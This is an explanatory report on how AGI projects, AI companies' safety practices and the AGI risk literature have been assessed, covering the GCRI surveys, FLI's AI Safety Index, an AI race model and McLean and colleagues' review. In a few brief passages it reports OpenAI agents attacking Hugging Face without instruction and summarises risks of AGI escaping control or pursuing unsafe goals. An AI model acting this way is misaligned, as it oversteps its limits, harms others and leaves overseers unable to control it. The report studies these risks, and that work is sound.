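The surveyors coded Facebook's CommAI project as moderate because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, an organisation that had expressed concern about safety, though they noted that CommAI itself had no direct involvement. They also classified Leabra, an academic project, inconsistently. They listed it as "active" in its entry because of a 2017 paper with some initial ideas for safer AGI, but according to their introduction to the entries, the same paper should have made it "moderate".

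Moving Cyc and Cognitive Science & Solutions out of the active group would lower its share only from 25% to 22%. These cases matter more to anyone who takes "active" to mean that a project was taking adequate precautions. The code means only that, as far as the surveyors could tell, a project was making some effort, whether or not the effort was any good.

### What experts thought laboratories should do

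An assessor needs a standard to judge whether an effort is adequate. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked experts what that standard should include. Their questionnaire concerned "AGI labs", meaning organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the stated goal of building AGI. They also included Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar research.

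Of the 92 experts invited from AGI labs, universities, civil society and elsewhere, 51 replied to the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

Seven practices won agreement from 98% of respondents. They included assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning third-party audits, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, with an average rating of 0.4. Respondents were also less enthusiastic about labs scrutinising one another (0.7) and about avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6). They agreed more readily on precautions a lab could take by itself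 than on some that would involve its competitors or limit how fast it advanced.

This survey asked for the opinions of people chosen for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so it can't show what AI researchers in general believed. Agreeing was also easy, since respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the questionnaire and could endorse every practice without deciding which to give up if a lab could not afford them all.

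Respondents from AGI labs gave the most favourable ratings, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. This may be because Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do. The difference is also less certain than reported, because the test pooled all the ratings, treating up to 50 answers from one person as separate observations. The groups did not differ significantly on individual practices.

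The survey covered what labs ought to do, but not whether any lab was doing it. Finding that out takes a different kind of study, which has become more practical as attention has shifted to a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

### Grading nine companies

GCRI gave each of 72 projects one safety code. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers only nine companies but uses 37 indicators for each. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

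Its staff chose the companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in new models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The indicators are grouped into six domains. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain grades.

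| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
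| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The existential safety domain is closest to the concerns of the AGI literature. It covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company earned better than a D+. The panel found that even the three leading companies had no explicit safety strategy, and that they scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers.

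Small differences in the overall scores mean little. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table appears to be right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts disagreed by more than these margins. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much more informative than the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

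As with the two GCRI surveys, part of the change in results since the previous edition may come from changes in the method. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but between editions the institute added an expert to the panel and indicators for safety incidents and military use. Both indicators went into a domain where xAI received an F.

### Silence and disagreement

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, in xAI's case for the first time since the first edition.

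The GCRI surveyors had a separate code for projects they knew too little about. The index has no such category, so a company that discloses little tends to get a low grade. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts sometimes disagreed about how to interpret missing information. In assessing how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai treated whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported.

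Marking companies down for silence is reasonable because it encourages disclosure, and because the public has little reason to trust a powerful company that won't explain its precautions. But an F for a secretive company is weaker evidence of bad practice than an F for a company with a documented failure.

A Chinese company's silence about safety is especially hard to interpret, because the company may be preparing for draft laws and official standards before they come into force, whereas American companies often make voluntary commitments. The institute therefore gave its panel a summary of the Chinese rules and let the experts decide how much to infer from them about a company's behaviour.

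The companies have disputed some of the evidence. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used in such a strike, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

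Another difficulty is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it assesses. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Neither indicator can have much effect on an overall score, but a company could have sound reasons for not endorsing the statement or not answering the questionnaire. A reader who disagrees with the institute about policy may want to rely more on the evidence for each indicator than on the final grade.

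### Statements, procedures and conduct

An assessor can examine what a developer says, what procedures it has adopted, or what it does. The GCRI code depends mostly on public statements and papers, while the practices in the GovAI survey are largely procedures. The *AI Safety Index* covers all three and averages them, so a company's overall grade can hide large differences among the three.

The difference is clearest in the evidence on whistleblowing. The panel thought Meta's whistleblower protection policy was reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which an assessor who read only the policy would have missed.

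A procedure can also contain an exception that makes it much weaker. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but has no procedure linking them to decisions about releasing a model. Both companies would pass a simple check for whether a safeguard exists.

A company may follow its procedure but do so too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company for a period. Testing before public release can protect the public from a dangerous product, but it can't prevent an accident that happens inside the company before the testing is finished.

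In 2023, 98% of the experts who responded to the GovAI survey thought AGI labs should commission third-party audits of their models. Three years later, the panel found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some paid the outsiders who tested their models, and others disclosed little about whether testers could publish their findings. No company had run human uplift trials on the models covered by the index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm.

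Conduct is the most useful thing to measure and often the hardest. The index includes tests of how models behave, but several experts warned that a model could score well and still cause serious harm in use. The index also includes reported incidents, some of which are allegations in lawsuits that no court has decided. The institute can't verify most of what companies say about their internal practices, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

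Some other assessments are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* also rates these frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel assigns the grades. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and May 2024, assesses how much developers disclose.

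When an assessment measures only transparency, readers know what a high score means, and outsiders can check whether a company has published a document without judging how safe the company is. But a company that is entirely open about poor safety practices could score higher than a careful company that keeps its methods private. The *AI Safety Index* tries to answer the broader question of which companies behave responsibly, which requires more judgement.

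These methods all become less reliable if companies publish less. According to Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, frontier laboratories are disclosing less, and independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company still describes circumstances in which it would consider a pause, but these now depend partly on what its rivals are doing.

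The reason, according to Semafor's headline, was "to avoid slowing development". The new condition suggests a more specific argument, that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, the dangerous technology may still arrive and the company that stopped will have less influence over how it is built. Anthropic has since endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped.

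Critics can reply that a safety pledge matters most when it is hard to keep. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead will rarely apply if several companies are racing closely. Each company can also point to the others as its reason for continuing, the same problem as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AGI race. One member of the index's panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel wanted companies to treat the promise to pause as a unilateral red line.

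The disagreement is partly about what a pause by one company would achieve. It might persuade rivals or governments to act, or it might just change which company leads. Anthropic based its original pledge at least partly on the first possibility, but the company gives more weight to the second in its new policy. Assessing published policies cannot settle which is right.

The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, as Anthropic had. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a durable alternative.

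Despite this criticism, Anthropic's B- for its safety framework was the highest grade in that domain. The panel judged the framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review. A company can therefore have the best safety procedures on paper in its industry after withdrawing one of its most important promises. Predicting what a developer will do in a crisis requires knowing, as well as the grade, which commitments are still in force, what conditions apply to them, and whether the company can change them on its own.

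## How the 2017 and 2020 project surveys compare with who builds advanced AI in 2026

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that information about current projects could "provide insight into what future R&D might look like", although the GCRI surveyors did not try to predict who would build AGI. An official who read their report in 2020 would probably have used it to decide which developers to watch. Six years later, we can check how good a guide it would have been.

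The comparison requires a list of frontier developers in 2026, and there is no official one. The nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* are a reasonable starting point, though Mistral might not have qualified if the Future of Life Institute had selected companies by model rankings alone. A few other companies could arguably be included. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* that staff from Microsoft and from Thinking Machines, a newer laboratory, signed a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies.

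| Frontier developer in 2026 | Position in the 2020 survey |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Listed as a large project |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind listed as a large project; Google Brain left out as mainly narrow AI |
| Meta | Listed only through CommAI, a medium-sized Facebook project |
| Alibaba Cloud | Surveyors searched Alibaba and found no AGI project |
| Z.ai | Existed, but not among the 72 projects |
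| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not yet exist |

Five of the nine companies existed in 2020, and that year's survey listed projects at three of them. Those companies had only three of the survey's 72 projects, so an official who gave every project equal attention would have given nearly all of it to projects outside the nine companies.

The surveyors suggested that policymakers might do well to concentrate on the larger projects. Two of the four largest, OpenAI and DeepMind, became frontier developers. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were trying to simulate brains, and both ended without becoming frontier developers.

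The list was least useful for China. In 2020 the surveyors counted five Chinese-led projects: Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a small one on GitHub. None of them belongs to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. The surveyors may have missed Z.ai because they searched only in English, but that can't explain why they left out Alibaba, which they had looked at carefully.

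They had also found no AGI project at Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony or Twitter. The surveyors may well have been right about all seven companies in 2020, and they called the result notable given the companies' wealth. But a rich company's lack of an AGI project one year is weak evidence about what it will do later. The other six are not on the 2026 list, which means only that their models did not rank high enough. They could still have AGI projects.

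Facebook changed in a similar way. Its CommAI project had roughly 15 to 30 staff in 2020. By July 2026 the company, now called Meta, had a Superintelligence Lab. In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary name the lab's chief scientist as a signatory of the letter.

### Why the surveyors missed so many

The main reason was that the surveys excluded deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind said they were, so they were included. Google Brain was left out because the surveyors considered its work mainly narrow AI, but Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023.

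All the frontier developers of 2026 train large neural networks. Many of the deep-learning groups that the surveys left out were therefore closer to the later frontier than most of the projects the surveys described, which included cognitive architectures and attempts to copy the brain.

The surveyors warned that their picture of AGI projects would change if AGI could come from deep learning, and they noticed that projects were increasingly turning to neural networks. Whether anyone has now built AGI depends on the definition, but the warning was correct about who would build the most capable general-purpose systems.

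A second problem was that the size scale made no distinctions above about 50 staff, and the companies are now far bigger than that. The July 2026 letter had more than 1,100 signatories from nearly a dozen companies. That is an average of roughly 100 per company, about twice the staff a project needed to count as "large" in 2020.

The surveys also contain no figures for computing power, which developers often did not publish. Some scholars in the policy literature that Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed worried that AGI could emerge anywhere with enough talented researchers and "modest computing resources". That now seems badly wrong for frontier AI. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, reports that xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. If the surveys had included data on who could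 afford the computers, they might have focused more on Google and Alibaba and less on one-person projects on GitHub.

More data on existing projects would not have revealed the four companies that did not yet exist. Because researchers can leave one laboratory and start another within a few years, a list of organisations goes out of date faster than a list of the people who know how to build the systems. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and later started Thinking Machines, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

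### What the surveyors got right

The broader trends match 2026 better than the list of projects does. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw universities declining relative to companies, and all nine developers on the 2026 list are companies. They expected governments mainly to regulate private research. It is still fair to say that the private sector does the building, though governments have been slow to regulate it. They also found most projects, including all the larger ones, in the United States and allied countries. Six of the nine companies are based there, and the other three are Chinese.

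The surveyors were right to watch for a link between long-term research and short-term profit, though in 2020 they found only hints of one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. The prospect of profit increased investment, as the surveyors had expected, but several of the companies have responded to the idea of restrictions in a way few people would have predicted.

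### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the race model that the surveyors later gave as a reason for counting projects. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

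A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

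*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. It is therefore completely safe with a lead of at least *e*, but if it has no lead, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

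There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Setting *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

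Surprisingly, ignorance is safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results and compete on public leaderboards, so the bottom row is probably closer to the situation in 2026.

The rule that more teams mean more danger has an exception, which Fitzgerald and colleagues left out of their summary. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

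These percentages are not reliable estimates of real danger, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one winner, that all the teams dislike each other equally, and that cutting safety reliably saves time. Real companies release one AI model after another, and a careless company may lose months to an accident. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more useful for showing which facts about a race matter.

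The number of teams is one of those facts, and the surveys show how hard it is to measure. In the simplest case, with *μ* and *e* both set to 1, the risk is 99% for 72 teams, 75% for the four largest projects and 50% for two. Most of the 72 had no realistic chance of winning, so that number is clearly too high. Fitzgerald and colleagues pointed out that the model spreads capability evenly among the teams, and they wanted to know how evenly size was distributed in practice.

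### Was the race avoidable?

The 2020 survey said that a dangerous race "may be avoidable" because projects were concentrated in the United States and allied countries, had links to one another, and in many cases wanted to benefit humanity and so might care less about which of them succeeded.

Two of these reasons amount to low enmity. But the surveyors worried that the growing number of companies would put profit before safety, and that a group of projects with similar capabilities could start a race.

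By July 2026, people inside the companies were describing such a race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter mentioned earlier, employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

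The signers volunteered, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. But they are well placed to know how competition affects their employers, and a company's chief scientist has little obvious reason to invent this kind of pressure. Their account also matches the model, in which each team would prefer everyone to be careful but loses by being careful alone.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, meaning AI research done by AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although some headlines gave that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, pointed out this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought it had allowed people to sign even if they were not convinced it was time to slow down.

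In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued this because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

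He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

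The response somewhat supports the surveyors' hopes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Gold reported that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive had earlier endorsed a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an international standards body. Rivals would be unlikely to agree on so much in public if they thought each other's success would be a catastrophe.

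However, agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than slowing down. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release could prevent some misuse, but it would do little to reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, which comes from building the system.

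Karpf objects that Amodei is a strange choice to set the pace. Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve its lead, and Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules alone, which is Karpf's main concern. It is weaker evidence that Amodei is insincere, because even a sincere proposal would have to avoid ruining the companies that agreed to it.

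The evaluators are a better test, since laboratories give something up by letting them in. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but complained that the laboratories, partly to protect their intellectual property, were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised.

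If the evaluators get enough access, they could change the race in a way the basic model leaves out. In that model, teams learn about each other's capabilities, which usually makes matters worse, but they cannot check each other's precautions or make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that agreements could help teams escape the race to the bottom, but warned that secrecy could hinder the trust that agreements need. Evaluators might be able to confirm that a rival was keeping its promises without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough.

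Amodei also admits to a tension in his strategy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This works better if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy does more harm than good, because it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence and produces safety standards that he considers woefully inadequate. The surveyors had expected good intentions to reduce the desire to compete, but Anthropic competes partly because of its good intentions.

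The surveyors' optimism looks even weaker when applied to relations between countries. In 2020 they took the overlap between American and Chinese projects to suggest that the relationship was more cooperative than competitive. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei now rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. His position corresponds to a high value of *e* in the model.

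According to the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump turned down a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. It can help after an accident but does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

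The conditions that made the surveyors optimistic did not prevent a race from starting. Links between the companies may still help to slow it, and the July letter would have been hard to organise without them. It remains difficult to say whether a dangerous race was avoidable in 2020, because nobody seriously tried to stop it at the time.

### Hits, misses and findings that cannot be scored

A "miss" in this table is a finding that would have misled someone who used it to predict 2026, though it may have described 2020 accurately.

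| Finding in the surveys | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and DeepMind were among the four largest projects | Both are leading frontier developers | Hit |
| Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were the other two | Both have ended | Miss |
| Google Brain was mainly a narrow AI group | It is now part of Google DeepMind | Miss |
| Alibaba had no AGI project | Alibaba Cloud is a frontier developer | Miss |
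| Companies were gaining ground on universities | All nine frontier developers are companies | Hit |
| The larger projects were in the United States and allied countries | Six of the nine companies are there, and three are in China | Mostly a hit |
| The picture would change if AGI came from deep learning | Deep learning produced the most capable general systems | Hit, as a warning |
| Shared humanitarian goals could reduce competition | Company staff report intense competitive pressure | Miss |
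| American and Chinese projects were more cooperative than competitive | Both governments treat AI as a contest, despite the hotline | Miss |
| A dangerous race may be avoidable | Companies are racing while discussing how to slow down | Cannot yet be scored |
| No military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes | A secret programme would not be visible | Cannot be scored |
| No entry for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI | All four began after the 2020 survey | Cannot be scored |

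## How reviews select the AGI risk literature, and what they found

A review of AGI risk is harder to check than a survey of AGI projects. Readers can compare a survey with the companies that later reached the frontier, but most of the dangers in a review concern machines that nobody had built when the reviewers were writing. A review's findings therefore depend heavily on what the reviewers chose to read. The review by McLean and colleagues is a good main example because they published each step of their selection.

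### From 136 records to 16 articles

On 26 August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database for English-language articles containing "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI", "technological singularity" or "technological explosion". Articles also had to contain a term connected with harm or ethics: "safety", "risk", "danger", "threat", "accident", "security", "unintended behaviour", "societal impacts" or "value".

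The search produced 136 records, of which 61 came from Scopus, 58 from Web of Science and 17 from the ACM. After removing 39 duplicates, the reviewers read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 97 and rejected 80. They read the other 17 articles in full and kept 11. They found 18 more candidates in the bibliographies of the eligible articles and kept five, making 16 in all.

Nearly a third of the final set came from bibliographies, which suggests that the search terms missed many relevant articles. The reviewers complain, reasonably, that researchers use too many names for the same kind of machine. They list seven from the 16 articles, but their own search covered three of these, so the databases would not have returned an article that used only the term "superintelligent agent". The search also left out "intelligence explosion", although the reviewers use that phrase in their introduction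 for the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

The published search string joins its terms with AND and OR but has no brackets, so anyone repeating the search has to guess how the reviewers grouped the terms. A database that processed AND first would return every article containing the word "risk", whether or not it had anything to do with AI. The reviewers evidently grouped the terms sensibly, since they found only 136 records.

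The date of the search matters more, because McLean and colleagues stopped looking for articles more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Their review appeared online in August 2021 and in a printed volume in 2023, so the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary gives the later year. That date might lead readers to assume that the review covered ChatGPT.

### Testing the rules on three well-known works

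McLean and colleagues included an article only if it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and discussed the risks of AI at or above human level. They excluded books, preprints, conference papers, editorials, grey literature, other reviews, and commentaries on people's differing views about human-level AI.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known work on the subject, did not qualify because it is a book. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also did not qualify, because it is a preprint. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits this preprint with turning the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. The preprint set out five problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

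The rules exclude the 2015 review by Sotala and Yampolskiy because it is a review, even though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Physica Scripta*, and is entirely about catastrophic risk from AGI. Such a rule makes sense in medicine, where including both a trial and a review of that trial would count the same patients twice. That reason is weaker when the literature consists of arguments, because a review may contain the fullest statement of an argument.

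McLean and colleagues excluded Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from the works they searched for risks, but the book still helped to define the problem. Their introduction cites it for the claim that humanity will have only one chance to manage AGI properly.

The reviewers seem to have broken their own selection rule once. Their reference list gives "Nine ways to bias open-source artificial general intelligence toward friendliness", by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, as a chapter in an edited book. They may have used a version published elsewhere, but the version they cite should not be among the 16 works reviewed.

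McLean and colleagues found few articles and conclude that there is "a dearth of peer reviewed literature" on the risks of AGI. But they counted only journal articles that used certain words, which excluded conference papers. The reviewers acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences. Their worry about policymakers is more persuasive. Bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed research, so officials might not take a danger seriously if scholars discuss it mainly in books and blog posts.

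### The six categories

McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in the 16 articles into six categories.

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers | Failures to contain, confine or control an AGI during development, and loss of control afterwards |
| AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals | Human attempts to make an AGI's goals safe, and whether the AGI keeps its own goals safe as it improves itself |
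| Development of unsafe AGI | The race to build the first AGI, which could produce poor-quality and unsafe systems and increase political tensions |
| AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with no human morals, with the wrong ones, or without the capacity for moral reasoning and judgement |
| Inadequate management of AGI | Whether existing risk management and legal processes could cope |
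| Existential risks | Risks to humanity as a whole, including "unfriendly" AGI and human suffering |

Some of these are causes and others are outcomes, so one disaster could belong in several rows. For example, a company might rush to beat a rival, give its system a badly chosen goal, lose control of it and cause human extinction.

Two articles are hard to place in any of the six categories. Salvador Pueyo discussed the environmental and social effects of superintelligence in a neoliberal economy, and recommended "degrowth", a deliberate reduction in economic activity, as an alternative. Chen and Lee studied what people thought advanced AI would do to 12 occupations, from translators to surgeons. The reviewers recorded the social impact of AGI as a risk in both articles, but none of the six definitions mentions jobs or the environment, so someone who read only the list of categories would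 not know that these subjects had come up.

The reviewers also noticed that none of the articles dealt specifically with defence or healthcare. They suggest that military research might be confidential, or might not focus on risk. A simpler explanation is that their search missed it, because people who write about autonomous weapons have little reason to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", and much of their work appears as reports.

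The articles also recommend ways to control the risks. Together these make a useful set of options, but some of them conflict, so nobody could adopt them all as a plan. Boyles favours creating artificial moral agents, while Brundage stresses the limits of machine ethics. Torres wants developers to cooperate and not to cut corners on safety to finish first. Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, though they want the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow and closely supervised. Naudé and Dimitri treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears its costs whether it wins or loses, and suggest a second prize so that less depends on coming first. Nindler proposes an international treaty and an enforcement agency, with military force as a last resort.

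### How the articles reached their conclusions

Eight of the 16 articles were purely philosophical. Five used some kind of model, two examined existing standards or laws, one used a questionnaire, and none reported an experiment on an AI system.

Only Chen and Lee's study collected new answers from the public, and its respondents were university students in Taiwan. The models contain more mathematics than the philosophical articles, but they also depend on judgement. One model, by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, used the opinions of experts who disagreed. Bostrom and Goertzel, for example, differed on whether containment would fail and whether human attempts to make an AGI's goals safe would succeed. In another article, James Miller used probability theory to argue that humanity should be more optimistic if it had good evidence for two existential risks, unfriendly AGI and the "great filter",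 than for only one. The great filter is a supposed barrier that stops civilizations from lasting long enough to spread through space. Miller's argument may be right, but it is not based on observations of AI.

McLean and colleagues found that only three articles described what the AGI would do. Chen and Lee named occupations, self-driving cars and smart homes. Narain and colleagues wrote about manufacturing, communication and technology. For Bradley's article, the reviewers recorded "malicious AI", which describes the AI's intent but gives very little information about its purpose. The other 13 articles discussed AGI in general.

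The reviewers consider this a serious weakness. Several of them work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems interact. Formal risk assessment in that field begins with a system's tasks and goals, and recent methods also require a description of its surroundings. The reviewers argue that nobody can accurately forecast the range of risks without these details.

In their medical example, an AGI told to eradicate cancer might work out that the quickest method is to kill everyone with a genetic predisposition to it. With a task this specific, an assessor can ask whether the system only advises doctors or can act on patients directly, who approves its decisions, and whether anyone could stop it in time. An article about AGI in general doesn't provide the details needed for such an assessment.

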